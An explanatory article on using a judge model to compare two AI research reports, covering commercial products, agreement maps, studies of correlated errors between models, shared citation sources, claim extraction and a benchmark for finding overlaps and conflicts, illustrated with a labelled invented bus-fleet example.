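# Using a judge model to compare and reconcile two AI research reports

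## What a judge model does with two research reports

One way to check AI-written research is to have a judge model compare two reports. Two AI models research the same question separately, and each writes a report. A third model, the judge, reads both and lists where they agree, where they conflict and what appears in only one. Software companies began selling this as a product feature in early 2026, for uses such as investment research and business decisions.

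The two reports come from research agents. A research agent is a language model with search tools that breaks a question into parts, searches for sources over many rounds and writes up its findings with citations. Developers usually sell this service as "deep research". Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much text such agents take in and produce on *DRACO*, a set of 100 test questions. Perplexity's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took in about 779,000 tokens (word fragments) per question and produced about 8,800, in roughly four minutes. OpenAI's o3 agent took half an hour and produced nearly 25,000. The user sees only the finished report, which is one reason to want a second one on the same question.

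A judge model is a language model that assesses or compares texts written by other models. The practice took hold in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Its choices matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it gave a single verdict on each pair of short answers, whereas comparing two long reports takes dozens of small verdicts.

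Each of those verdicts concerns a claim, which is a single statement from a report that can be true or false on its own. "The bus costs $800,000 and lasts twelve years" contains two claims. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) also proposes grading an agent's output only on its substantive claims, because an overall grade for a long report mixes substance with style.

### Products that compare reports

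Council, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher agent, follows the procedure most closely. Microsoft's gauravanand (2026) described the steps in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* at the launch on March 30. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model research the user's question at the same time, and each writes a complete report. A dedicated judge model then summarises the main findings, points out where the reports agree or diverge (including differences in magnitude, framing or interpretation) and picks out what each report adds. *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, calls this summary a "cover letter". Both full reports stay available underneath, so a reader can check any line of the letter against them.

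Council is still in preview and is limited to members of Frontier, a Microsoft program for experimental features, according to its help page. Microsoft (2026) now plans general release for December 2026 instead of July, according to the public roadmap entry it updated on August 4.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had released its own Model Council in February, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). It uses three models, and AiNews' *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples. A separate synthesizer model compares the three answers, resolves discrepancies where it can and writes one answer that marks where the models agreed and where they differed. At launch, Perplexity offered the feature only on the web, to Max subscribers.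 The main difference from Microsoft's design is that the user first reads a merged answer instead of a guide to two separate reports.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted a small program called LLM Council in November 2025. In his description, reprinted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several models answer the same question, then review and rank one another's answers with the models' names removed. A "chairman" model then writes the final response. The program is best treated as a demonstration, because Karpathy wrote it over a weekend, largely with AI assistants, and VentureBeat quotes his warning that he would not support it.

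The most explicit list of comparisons comes from Fusion, which OpenRouter released on June 13, 2026. OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one service. Its *Fusion* page describes a panel of models that researches the user's prompt and a judge that sorts the results into consensus, contradictions, partial coverage, unique insights and blind spots. The final answer draws on that analysis. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes an open-source version that records what happened and uses one model call for the comparison and another for the writing, so an operator can test the comparison by itself.

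### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A city transport office asks two research agents whether it should replace its 120 diesel buses with battery-electric ones. Report A makes 40 claims and report B makes 45. A careful reader finds that 20 of A's claims have a counterpart in B. Of these 20 pairs, 14 agree, 4 conflict and 2 differ in degree. That leaves 20 claims that only A makes and 25 that only B makes.

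The table that holds all this is an agreement map. It pairs the two reports' claims and gives a label to each pair and to each claim without a partner. For the buses it has 65 rows, 20 for the pairs and 45 for the rest. Five of them look like this:

| Report A | Report B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An electric bus costs about twice as much to buy as a diesel bus. | The purchase price is roughly double that of a diesel bus. | Agreement |
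| The depot's present grid connection can charge the whole fleet. | The depot needs a larger grid connection before it can charge the whole fleet. | Conflict |
| Electric buses cut maintenance costs by about 20%. | Electric buses cut maintenance costs by about 35%. | Difference of degree |
| The national grant for electric buses closes in June 2027. | (no counterpart) | Unique to A |
| Two of the four manufacturers quote delivery times above 18 months. | (no counterpart) | Unique to B |

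A conflict is a pair of claims about the same matter that cannot both be true. In a difference of degree, the claims point the same way but differ in size, certainty or scope. For example, both reports expect cheaper maintenance but disagree about how much cheaper. A unique claim has no counterpart in the other report and may be a discovery or a mistake. Even when the reports agree, as they do on the purchase price, both could be wrong, because two models can make the same mistake.

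A judge model that builds such a map will get some rows wrong, and three standard measures describe how. Suppose the judge marks 5 of the 20 pairs as conflicts, and 3 of those 5 are among the 4 conflicts that the person found. Precision is the share of the judge's marks that are right: 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real conflicts that the judge caught: 3 out of 4, or 75%. F1 combines the two into one number:

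F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, even if the other is high. A judge that marked all 20 pairs as conflicts would have 100% recall and 20% precision. The plain average of those is 60%, but the F1 is only 33%.

F1 gives precision and recall the same weight, which someone who relies on the map may not want. The transport office can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by looking up the two sentences and seeing that they are compatible. A missed conflict is worse because nobody has a reason to look for it. If the judge overlooks the row about the grid connection, the city may order buses that it cannot charge.

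### Four jobs under one name

In these products, a "judge" can be a model that picks the better report, shows where the two agree, settles a conflict between them or writes a merged summary. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

When a judge model picks the better of two reports, it gives one verdict on the whole text. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this task, and the models in Karpathy's program do it when they rank one another. A judge can pick the better bus report without detecting that the two disagree about the grid connection. Factors such as the reports' length or their order in the prompt can also bias its choice.

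Mapping agreement means finding the two sentences about the grid connection, perhaps pages apart and in different words, and detecting that they contradict each other. The judge can do this without working out which one is right. Settling the conflict requires working that out, which usually takes evidence from outside both reports, in this case the electricity company's figure for the depot. A judge that only rereads the reports can do little more than favour the one with better arguments or citations.

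A merged summary can introduce its own problems. For example, "The depot may need some electrical work" reads well and contradicts neither report, but it hides a conflict between them that nobody has resolved.

Accounts of the products often treat these jobs as one. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* first describes Council's third model as comparing the two reports and, a few lines later, as merging them. Council writes a summary but leaves both reports intact. Perplexity's synthesizer maps, settles and merges. If its answer on the grid connection is wrong, the user cannot easily tell whether it missed the conflict, settled it wrongly or dropped it while writing the merged report.

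### What the published scores measure

The best-known figure from Microsoft's launch, a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO, is for a different feature, Critique, which produces one report and doesn't use a judge to compare two independent ones. According to the roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), a GPT model drafts the report and a Claude model reviews it for accuracy, completeness and sound citations. The reviewer then improves the draft.

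DRACO scores finished reports. Each of its 100 questions comes with about 39 criteria, which experts drafted with a model's help. About half concern factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for errors such as dangerous medical advice. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share of the available points that a report earns. The best system that Zhong and colleagues tested, Perplexity's agent on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 as judge. Critique scored 7.0 points higher, with a standard error of 1.9, which puts it at about 57.4.

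That comparison is between Microsoft's whole system and a competitor's, so it does not isolate the effect of the second model. gauravanand also compared Researcher with and without Critique, which comes closer to isolating it. Adding the reviewer raised the scores for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. This is fair evidence that a second model can improve a draft, although the judge, GPT-5.2, came from the same developer as the drafting model.

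DRACO also shows how much a verdict can depend on the judge. The Perplexity agent that scored 50.4 under GPT-5.2 scored 70.5 under Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 under Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept their order under all three judges, but some lower-ranked systems changed places. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points when Gemini graded and lost to it by about nine when Sonnet did. All three judges ran with reasoning low or switched off, and newer models have since appeared, so the gaps may differ in size for current judges. But the judges graded long reports, so in that respect the result applies better to research reports than the 2023 work on chatbot answers does.

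Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for Council itself in the launch post, the notice to administrators or the help page, such as how many conflicts the cover letter misses or how many of the agreements it reports are real. A DRACO score could not provide these figures, because the benchmark treats each system as a black box and Zhong and colleagues leave testing separate components to later work.

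Fusion offers the nearest thing to evidence, since its final answer depends on a judge's comparison. OpenRouter's Thomas ran it on DRACO in June 2026 and reported the results in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*. A panel of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as synthesizer, scored 69.0%, while the best single model, Fable 5, scored 65.3%. Both figures exclude seven questions that Fable 5's content filters blocked. Thomas used a newer grading judge than Zhong and colleagues did, so the scores are not directly comparable with theirs.

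Another of his runs makes it harder to credit the gain to comparing different models. Opus 4.8 alone scored 58.8%. When it combined two of its own separate runs, the result scored 65.5%. Replacing one of those runs with one from GPT-5.5 raised the score to 67.6%. So a second attempt and a rewrite by the same model accounted for about three-quarters of the 8.8-point improvement. Similarly, in an earlier test in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026), adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 left the score almost unchanged, at 65.9% against 66.0%.

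These scores are for merged answers. A writer can fill gaps in one report from the other and score higher even if the judge's list missed half the contradictions. Thomas gives no precision or recall for the list.

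## Choosing two report writers whose mistakes differ

A second report exposes a mistake in the first only if the second writer does not make the same mistake. Suppose report A in the invented bus example has the purchase price wrong. If report B gives a different price, the agreement map shows a conflict and someone looks up the figure. If B gives no price, the claim is unique to A, and the reader can see that B does not support it. But if B has the same wrong price, the map shows an agreement, and the reader trusts the price more than they would from A alone.

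Two measures describe how far the mistakes of two models overlap. The correlation of their errors shows whether they fail on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on about 4 questions (20% of 20%). If both fail on 10, then

correlation = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

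A correlation of 0 means the models fail together no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

The other measure, agreement when both are wrong, is the share of joint failures on which the two models give the same wrong answer. If they do so on 6 of those 10 questions, the rate is 60%. A judge model would mark those 6 as agreements, and nobody would have a reason to check them. The other 4 would appear as conflicts in which neither side is right. Someone choosing two report writers needs both measures, because the correlation treats all 10 joint failures alike and the agreement rate does not show how often joint failures happen.

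### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of another 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

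Their third dataset is a little closer to the judgements in a research report. Twenty models rated the fit between CV and job description in 1,800 combinations, and people rated 450 of these. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers was about 13 points higher on HELM and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face. This makes it harder to find two strong report writers whose mistakes differ. Part of the effect may come from the questions, since a strong model mostly fails where a wrong option is close to the right one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options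 alike. The newest models in their CV test date from late 2024.

Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905.

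Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. But the pool also included two models that scored below 0.6, and weak voters can outvote a strong one even when their errors are only weakly correlated. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which is a reason to prefer a map to a vote, because a map keeps the minority answer visible. None of the models had web access, so a research agent that could look up the statute might avoid many of these mistakes.

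Multiple-choice tests make identical mistakes more likely than reports do, because they offer fewer ways to be wrong. But they also allow lucky guesses, which hide questions that no model can answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the effect of guessing by asking the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). Chen counted a question as a joint failure even if the models gave different wrong answers, so some of the 10 would show up as conflicts if two of these models wrote reports.

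In code, another kind of open-ended output, the overlap depends on the kind of mistake. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that about 55% of the non-existent modules that models named when writing in the programming language Rust appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of their other inventions. The paper suggests that the shared inventions are likely due to gaps in the training data. By analogy, two report writers may be more likely to invent the same organisation or regulation than to make the same slip in an argument.

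### Does a different developer help?

Models from different developers might make different mistakes, because companies train them on different data and in different ways. Chen found a small effect of this kind in a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kim and colleagues found the same effect on both leaderboards, but could not distinguish it from chance in the CV test.

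Two studies from November 2026 give less support to the idea that models from different families make different mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models (models anyone can download) to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether pairs of models accept the same false claims. They used 15 open-weight models from five families and read each model's verdict from its internal activations with a simple classifier, called a probe. Errors correlated less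 across families than within them, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size.

| Study | Measure | Same developer or family, against different |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 6.6 points higher |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 2.2 points higher |
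| Chen, easier questions | Correlation of errors | 0.53 against 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | Correlation of errors | 0.40 against 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, two kinds of probe | Correlation of errors | 0.36 against 0.26; 0.42 against 0.35 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of average error per question | 0.833 against 0.825 |

Some of the disagreement comes from other things the models have in common. On Hugging Face, where many entries are adaptations of the same open model, a shared architecture added another 7.6 points to the agreement on wrong answers. In the Fermi study, pairs of models from the same generation had more similar errors than other pairs (0.871 against 0.824). Models from different companies can also make very similar mistakes. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although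 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Manrique and colleagues found that models cluster by ability, not by developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, and two accurate models often match because both are right, so the result is little evidence about shared mistakes. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of invented facts in answers to questions, suggests that models from the same developer do tend to share mistakes. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had a 61.6% overlap in the questions on which they invented facts, and two DeepSeek models had 65.8%. GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%, partly because it invented facts on fewer questions.

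On this evidence, choosing a second model from a different developer probably helps a little, but choosing a different model at all matters much more. In the Fermi study, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. Chen found a similar gap, between 0.80 for repeated answers from one strong model and 0.42 for answers from six models of similar accuracy. A second run of the same model can still add material, as Thomas's Fusion results suggest, but it is a poor check on the first run's mistakes.

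Even a real drop in correlation removes fewer shared mistakes than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. With the earlier figures, 20% errors each and a correlation of 0.375, the overlap is 0.04 + 0.06, or 10%. Lowering the correlation by 0.10, about the largest gap in the table, reduces the overlap to 8.4%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.375 reduces it to 7.0%.

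The measured results fit this. With one kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With the other kind, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether its members share a family. The exact rates may not carry over from probes to written reports, but the arithmetic holds for any two writers who assess the same claims.

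With three or more writers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen proved that two sets of models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations and still differ in this rate. In the largest pool, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems, about two and a half times what a standard estimate from the pairwise correlations predicted. A product that uses three writers, such as Perplexity's Model Council, therefore needs a direct count of how often all three fail together.

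### Shared sources and shared questions

Most of these tests concern models that answer from memory. Web search lets a research agent correct a mistaken memory, but it also gives two agents new ways to make the same mistake. They may read the same page, read different pages that repeat one flawed source, or start from a badly worded question.

Audits find that AI search products rarely cite the same pages. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) put 15 commercial questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June. He measured the overlap between each pair of citation lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. The average was 0.008, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. The questions were all about software for tracking visibility in AI search, the field Tannenbaum's company works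 in. The products also gave ordinary search answers rather than long reports.

Low overlap between two products' citations does not show that their evidence is independent, because even a single agent rarely cites the same pages twice. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) ran Google's Deep Research agent ten times on one cybersecurity question. A typical report cited 79 pages, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or one or two shared pages. The organisations, products and other named things in the reports overlapped more, at 0.12. They compared web addresses and did not check whether different pages carried the same information.

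The overlap may be larger in fields with a smaller literature. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, compares the deep research tools of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Even with the most consistent tool, about 70% of the references changed between two runs of the same prompt. The guide proposes treating the few papers that recur across runs and tools as a "high confidence set". Recurrence is a risky test of truth, since a paper may recur because it is easy to find.

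Different pages can also come from the same websites. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compares the sites that Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited over many questions about cars and consumer electronics. In one of these fields, each product shared between 32% and 44% of its sites with at least one of the other two. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that citations from four AI search products cluster on some sites, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68, on a scale from 0 (every site gets equally many citations) to 1 (a single site gets them all).

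Different sources don't necessarily lead to different answers either. *Ask Again* (2026) measures how similar the ranked lists from AI search products are when the same question is repeated, with 1 meaning identical lists. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query had an average similarity of 0.82 when they cited the same sites and 0.77 when the cited sites differed. Both answers in each pair came from one product, so these averages don't show how much two developers' agents would differ.

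The likely cause of a shared mistake depends on the topic. Models may rely on what they learned in training for well-known subjects, but may have only a few pages to draw on for obscure ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, found small signs that sources narrow in this way. When questions moved from famous brands to niche ones, the share of distinct sites among the citations fell from 74% to 69%, and overlap between AI products rose by about one point. They also had GPT-4o rank products and services from search extracts after swapping two names throughout the text. Its rankings moved by 2.6 places on average for well-known names and 4.6 for obscure ones. Shuffling the extracts moved them almost as far, by 2.3 and 4.2 places, so the test is stronger evidence that rankings of obscure names are unstable than that they follow what the extracts say.

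In the bus example, a regional news site and a trade magazine might both take the 20% saving on maintenance from one manufacturer's press release. If each agent cited a different one of these articles, the two reports would cite no page in common but repeat the same unsupported figure. The closing date of the national grant might appear on only one government page. If that page is out of date, a second agent will probably find the same wrong date even with a different search tool.

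A faulty question can mislead every model at once. Several of the hardest items in the Colombian law test referred to a document that the prompt did not include, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". At most one of the 15 models got each of these right. Research questions can have subtler faults. The transport office asks only whether to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones, so both agents may leave out hybrids or a slower replacement schedule. If both do, the agreement map cannot show the omission.

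### Making the choice

Two models of similar, high accuracy from different developers, as in Microsoft's Council, are a sensible starting point. Better evidence than the company names comes from a trial in which both models write reports on the user's own kind of question, with known answers, and the user counts the claims that both get wrong in the same way. A small trial can only rule out a bad pair. Chen's 10 joint failures in 79 questions are compatible with a true rate of 6% to 22%, and even 17 in 330 leave a range of 3% to 8%.

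The two agents should also use separate search tools where possible. Models from different developers may share a search index if they run on the same platform, while two products from one company may use different indexes. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google's ordinary search results and its AI Overviews had 18% of their sources in common. Letting each agent write its own search queries also adds some variety. In *Ask Again*, answers from different queries were less alike than answers from the same query, by 0.06 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Perplexity. For the most important claims, someone still has to trace both reports' citations to their origin.

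Neither writer should see the other's draft. In the Fermi study, copies of a model worked in teams of five, saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, while the error the copies shared barely changed. Copies that revised without seeing other answers improved at least as much, and their answers spread further apart. If report writers behave the same way, exchanging drafts would turn conflicts into agreements without making the claims more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about teams of different models, because a software fault garbled some of the answers the agents saw.

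Giving the writers different instructions is a less certain way to make their mistakes differ. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a mixed team its own estimation method, the team's error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For research reports, it seems safer to give both writers the same question and let their plans differ, since different questions would produce claims that the judge cannot pair.

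One report from a stronger model is sometimes a better choice than two reports from different models. Chen took majority votes in all 455 possible groups of three from the 15-model pool. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones. Mixing did help among models of similar accuracy. In one test, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

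In an agreement map, a weak second writer doesn't spoil a strong one's answer, as it can in a vote or an average, but it does add false conflicts and doubtful unique claims that take time to check. The two models in the earlier illustration each got 20 answers in 100 wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 6. Even if a person settled every conflict correctly, those 6 mistakes would remain. A single model with a 5% error rate would leave 5 without any checking. A buyer who can afford either that model or the pair should choose the single model, and so should a buyer who has nobody to work through the conflicts.

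## Splitting the reports into claims and pairing them

To build an agreement map, a judge model splits each report into claims, keeping each claim's date, scope and citation. It then looks for possible counterparts in the other report and confirms which ones concern the same matter. Some products do all of this in a single model call, but each step can still fail separately.

### Claims that stand alone

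The judge compares claims outside their original paragraphs, so each claim has to keep its meaning without the surrounding text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that a reader can understand the claim on its own and that it means the same thing as it did in context. The second requirement is easier to violate without noticing.

Suppose report A in the invented bus example contains this sentence: "In last winter's trial the electric bus ran 160 km on one charge, and its battery carries an eight-year warranty." Report B gives a range of 240 km in summer.

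| Good split of A's sentence | Bad split of A's sentence |
|---|---|
| In the city's trial in winter 2025–26, the electric bus ran 160 km on one charge. | The electric bus runs 160 km on one charge. |
| The battery of the electric bus in the city's trial carries an eight-year warranty. | Its battery carries an eight-year warranty. |
| | The trial took place last winter. |

After the good split, the two ranges are unique claims, since a bus can run 160 km in winter and 240 km in summer. After the bad split, the judge compares 160 km with 240 km and reports a false conflict, which raises the number of conflicts in the map from four to five. Report A has 41 claims instead of 40, because the season of the trial is now a separate claim. The judge may also fail to pair the warranty with a matching claim in B, because "its" no longer refers to anything.

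Some long phrases should stay whole when a report is split into claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) gives rules for splitting the output of research agents. A statement that a job is on offer in two cities can become two claims. But a search for the oldest closed issue with a certain label in a software module has to stay whole, because the oldest issue in the module may not have that label. Under these rules, the model also drops a claim if it cannot work out what a pronoun refers to. For comparing reports, it seems safer to keep such a claim and flag it, since a dropped claim cannot show up as a conflict.

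*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes storing a claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers. For example, one sentence puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The population figure is the core, and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. RefChecker, an older method, splits the sentence into three statements, one of which gives the figure without the date or the exclusion. VeriScore, another older method, keeps everything in one sentence. Separate qualifiers suit an agreement map because the judge can check whether two claims differ in the core or only in date or scope.

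Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 200 long answers by GPT-4, and two judge models checked the results:

| Method | Claims that kept the source's meaning | Claims that stood alone | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 91–93% | 91–92% | 5,198 |
| VeriScore | 96–97% | 97–98% | 10,686 |
| TriQua | 98–99% | 94–95% | 10,032 |

These rates come from models, not people, so they are better for comparing the methods than as exact error rates. The last column shows that one method found twice as many claims as another in the same texts. Both reports should therefore go through the same splitter, and a total in an agreement map, such as "25 claims only in B", depends partly on the method.

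Recent models split research reports into claims fairly well. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the claims that models extracted with lists made by human annotators. GPT-5.2 covered 96% of the annotators' claims when given ten sentences at a time and 93% when given twenty. GPT-5-mini covered 92% and 91%. At these rates, between one and four of report A's 40 claims would be missed before the comparison began. GPT-5-mini also produced only about 5.5 claims per paragraph, compared with the annotators' 7.2, so it probably merged some.

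*MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes the errors a smaller model made when extracting claims from medical answers. Of 50 sets of claims, 12 split one fact into several redundant claims, 8 merged separate facts and 3 contained a claim that was not in the answer. The paper treats redundant claims as harmless because a fact-checker can still verify each one. In an agreement map, however, one agreement can fill three rows and make the reports look closer than they are. Merged claims are worse because no single label fits a pair that agrees on, for example, a battery's warranty but conflicts on its range. Keeping the original sentence beside each claim lets a reader spot invented claims.

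Splitting can also make a judge less accurate, so a sentence that makes only one claim is best left whole. When Liu and colleagues had models check short claims against supplied evidence, the models did best with the claims unsplit. Splitting them with TriQua lowered F1 from 86.2% to 85.9% for one Qwen model and from 87.6% to 83.5% for a smaller one.

### Keeping the citation with the claim

Research reports rarely repeat a citation in every sentence, so a claim can lose its source when the judge extracts it from its paragraph. Han and colleagues have a model trace each uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on. In their example, a report cites a source for solar cell efficiencies above 45%, and the next sentence explains the increase without a citation. The model carries the first sentence's citation over to the second. The inherited citation still needs checking, because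 the source may give the efficiency figure but not the explanation.

When a sentence has several citations, *RefVerifier* (2026) assigns each one only to the words it supports, so that a source for a bus's range does not also appear to support its price. It also records hedges such as "suggests", which an agreement map needs because two claims may differ only in certainty.

### A benchmark for the whole comparison

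Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested a task close to the full job. A model received two texts about the same subject and had to copy out every pair of sentences that agreed (an "overlap"), every pair that conflicted and every sentence with no counterpart. Their benchmark has 22,558 pairs of texts: 10,140 pairs of peer reviews of the same scientific paper, 6,753 pairs of news stories about the same event and 5,665 pairs of political articles. The texts average about 33 sentences, and a typical pair contains 8 overlaps, 2 conflicts and about 20 unique sentences on each side. Unique material is therefore at least as common in these texts as in the bus example.

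The benchmark compares whole sentences rather than the separate claims within them, and it has no label for a difference of degree. It labels incompatible figures as a conflict, so the 20% and 35% savings on bus maintenance would get that label.

Models made most of the labels. GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-Medium-3.5 each proposed overlaps and conflicts, and three models voted on every proposal. GPT-4.1-mini then picked out the unique sentences. Three people checked 5,388 labels from 120 pairs of texts and agreed with about 95% of the overlaps and unique sentences but only 83% of the conflicts. For another 100 pairs of texts, one person listed everything from scratch. Against those lists, the automatic labels had an F1 of 97% for overlaps, 94% for conflicts and 99% for unique sentences. Some of the mismatches were pairs the person had overlooked. The labels are good enough to compare models,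 though a judge's score for conflicts is less certain than its other scores.

Hossain and Karmaker tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, reached an F1 of 61% on overlaps, 49% on conflicts and 76% to 77% on unique sentences. Its precision on conflicts was 49% and its recall 55%. At those rates, it would list four or five conflicts between the two bus reports. About two of them would be real, and it would miss the other two real ones. Its precision on unique sentences was 69% for one text and 73% for the other, so roughly three in ten of the sentences it listed as unique were not unique.

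Some details of the test make these scores hard to apply to a product. A model got credit for a sentence only if enough of its words matched the labelled sentence in the same order (a score above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a correct finding in quite different words counted as an error. Hossain and Karmaker also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, because in a small trial it had been long without improving results. Prompting for step-by-step work helped some models, raising Qwen-3-32B from 32% to 44% on conflicts, but Gemma-4-31B fell slightly on conflicts and by 10 to 13 points on unique sentences. Scores also depended on the choice of texts. On the 100 pairs that one person had labelled, Gemma-4-31B scored 76% on overlaps and 61% on conflicts.

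### Recognising a pair is easier than finding it

To find out where models fail, Hossain and Karmaker gave five of them two easier tasks. In one, the model received a single pair of sentences and decided whether it was a real overlap or a real conflict. In the other, it received two short lists, made up only of sentences that belonged to some true pair, and had to match them. Gemma-4-31B's F1 scores were:

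| Task | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a ready-made pair | 90% | 87% |
| Match sentences from two short lists | 68% | 75% |
| Find the pairs in two full texts | 61% | 49% |

For overlaps, most of the loss comes from matching, where the model has the right sentences but connects the wrong ones. For conflicts, the largest loss comes when the model has to find the relevant sentences among all the others. The smallest model scored 76% on ready-made overlaps and 3% on full texts. The scores are not fully comparable, because a model can do fairly well on a yes-or-no question by guessing. Still, high accuracy on ready-made pairs, which other studies also report, is weak evidence that a judge can compare two whole reports.

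Hossain and Karmaker also sorted 300 of Gemma-4-31B's errors by type, taking 75 each from overlaps, conflicts and the two sets of unique sentences:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Copied the wrong stretch of text or reworded it | 22.7% |
| Missed a sentence or pair | 21.7% |
| Paired related sentences that neither agree nor conflict as claimed | 21.7% |
| Called a sentence unique although a counterpart exists | 15.0% |
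| Chose the wrong partner | 13.3% |
| Found the right pair but gave it the wrong label | 5.7% |

Copying errors would do little damage to an agreement map, so the benchmark is stricter than a reader needs. The third type produces false conflicts. In one case, one text reported that the head of the Catholic Church in the Philippines had criticised a government campaign, and the other said that most religious leaders had stayed silent. The model labelled this a conflict, but both statements can be true.

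False unique claims are the most serious errors for someone who relies on the map. They make up 30% of the 150 errors on unique sentences, the only errors among which they can occur. Different wording is a common cause of missed and mistaken matches. In 23% of all errors, the two texts expressed the connection in very different words.

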